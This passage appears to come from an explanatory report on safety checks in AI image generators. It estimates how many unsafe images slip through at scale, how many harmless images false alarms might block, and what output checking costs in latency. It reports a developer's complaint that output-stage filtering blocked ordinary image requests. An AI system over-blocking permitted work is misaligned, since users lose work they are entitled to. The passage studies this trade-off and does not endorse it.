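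Small failure rates still matter at the scale of these products. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with its tools. If one request in 1,000 resembled the hostile test prompts, and 1.09% of those produced an unsafe image, users would receive about 44,000 unsafe images a week. The one-in-1,000 rate is an assumption, since OpenAI doesn't publish how often people make such requests.

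False alarms could affect far more people. If the checks wrongly blocked one harmless image in 1,000, they would block about 4 million a week. Neither the Images 2.0 card nor the Images 2.5 card reports how often this happens.

In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complained about over-blocking. They had requested six images and received none, though they said ChatGPT always fulfilled the same kind of request. The error message gave the stage of the block as "output" and the category as "sexual". One complaint can't establish how common the problem is, but the message helps a developer see that the block came after the model had drawn the images, so the images themselves may need attention as well as the prompt's wording.

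Holding back an image until it has been checked adds relatively little to the wait. The fastest setting of Images 2.6 takes about six seconds, so a one-second check on the finished picture would lengthen the wait by about a sixth, provided the service doesn't show a partly finished preview. In the speech example, a two-second check made the user wait eight times as long.
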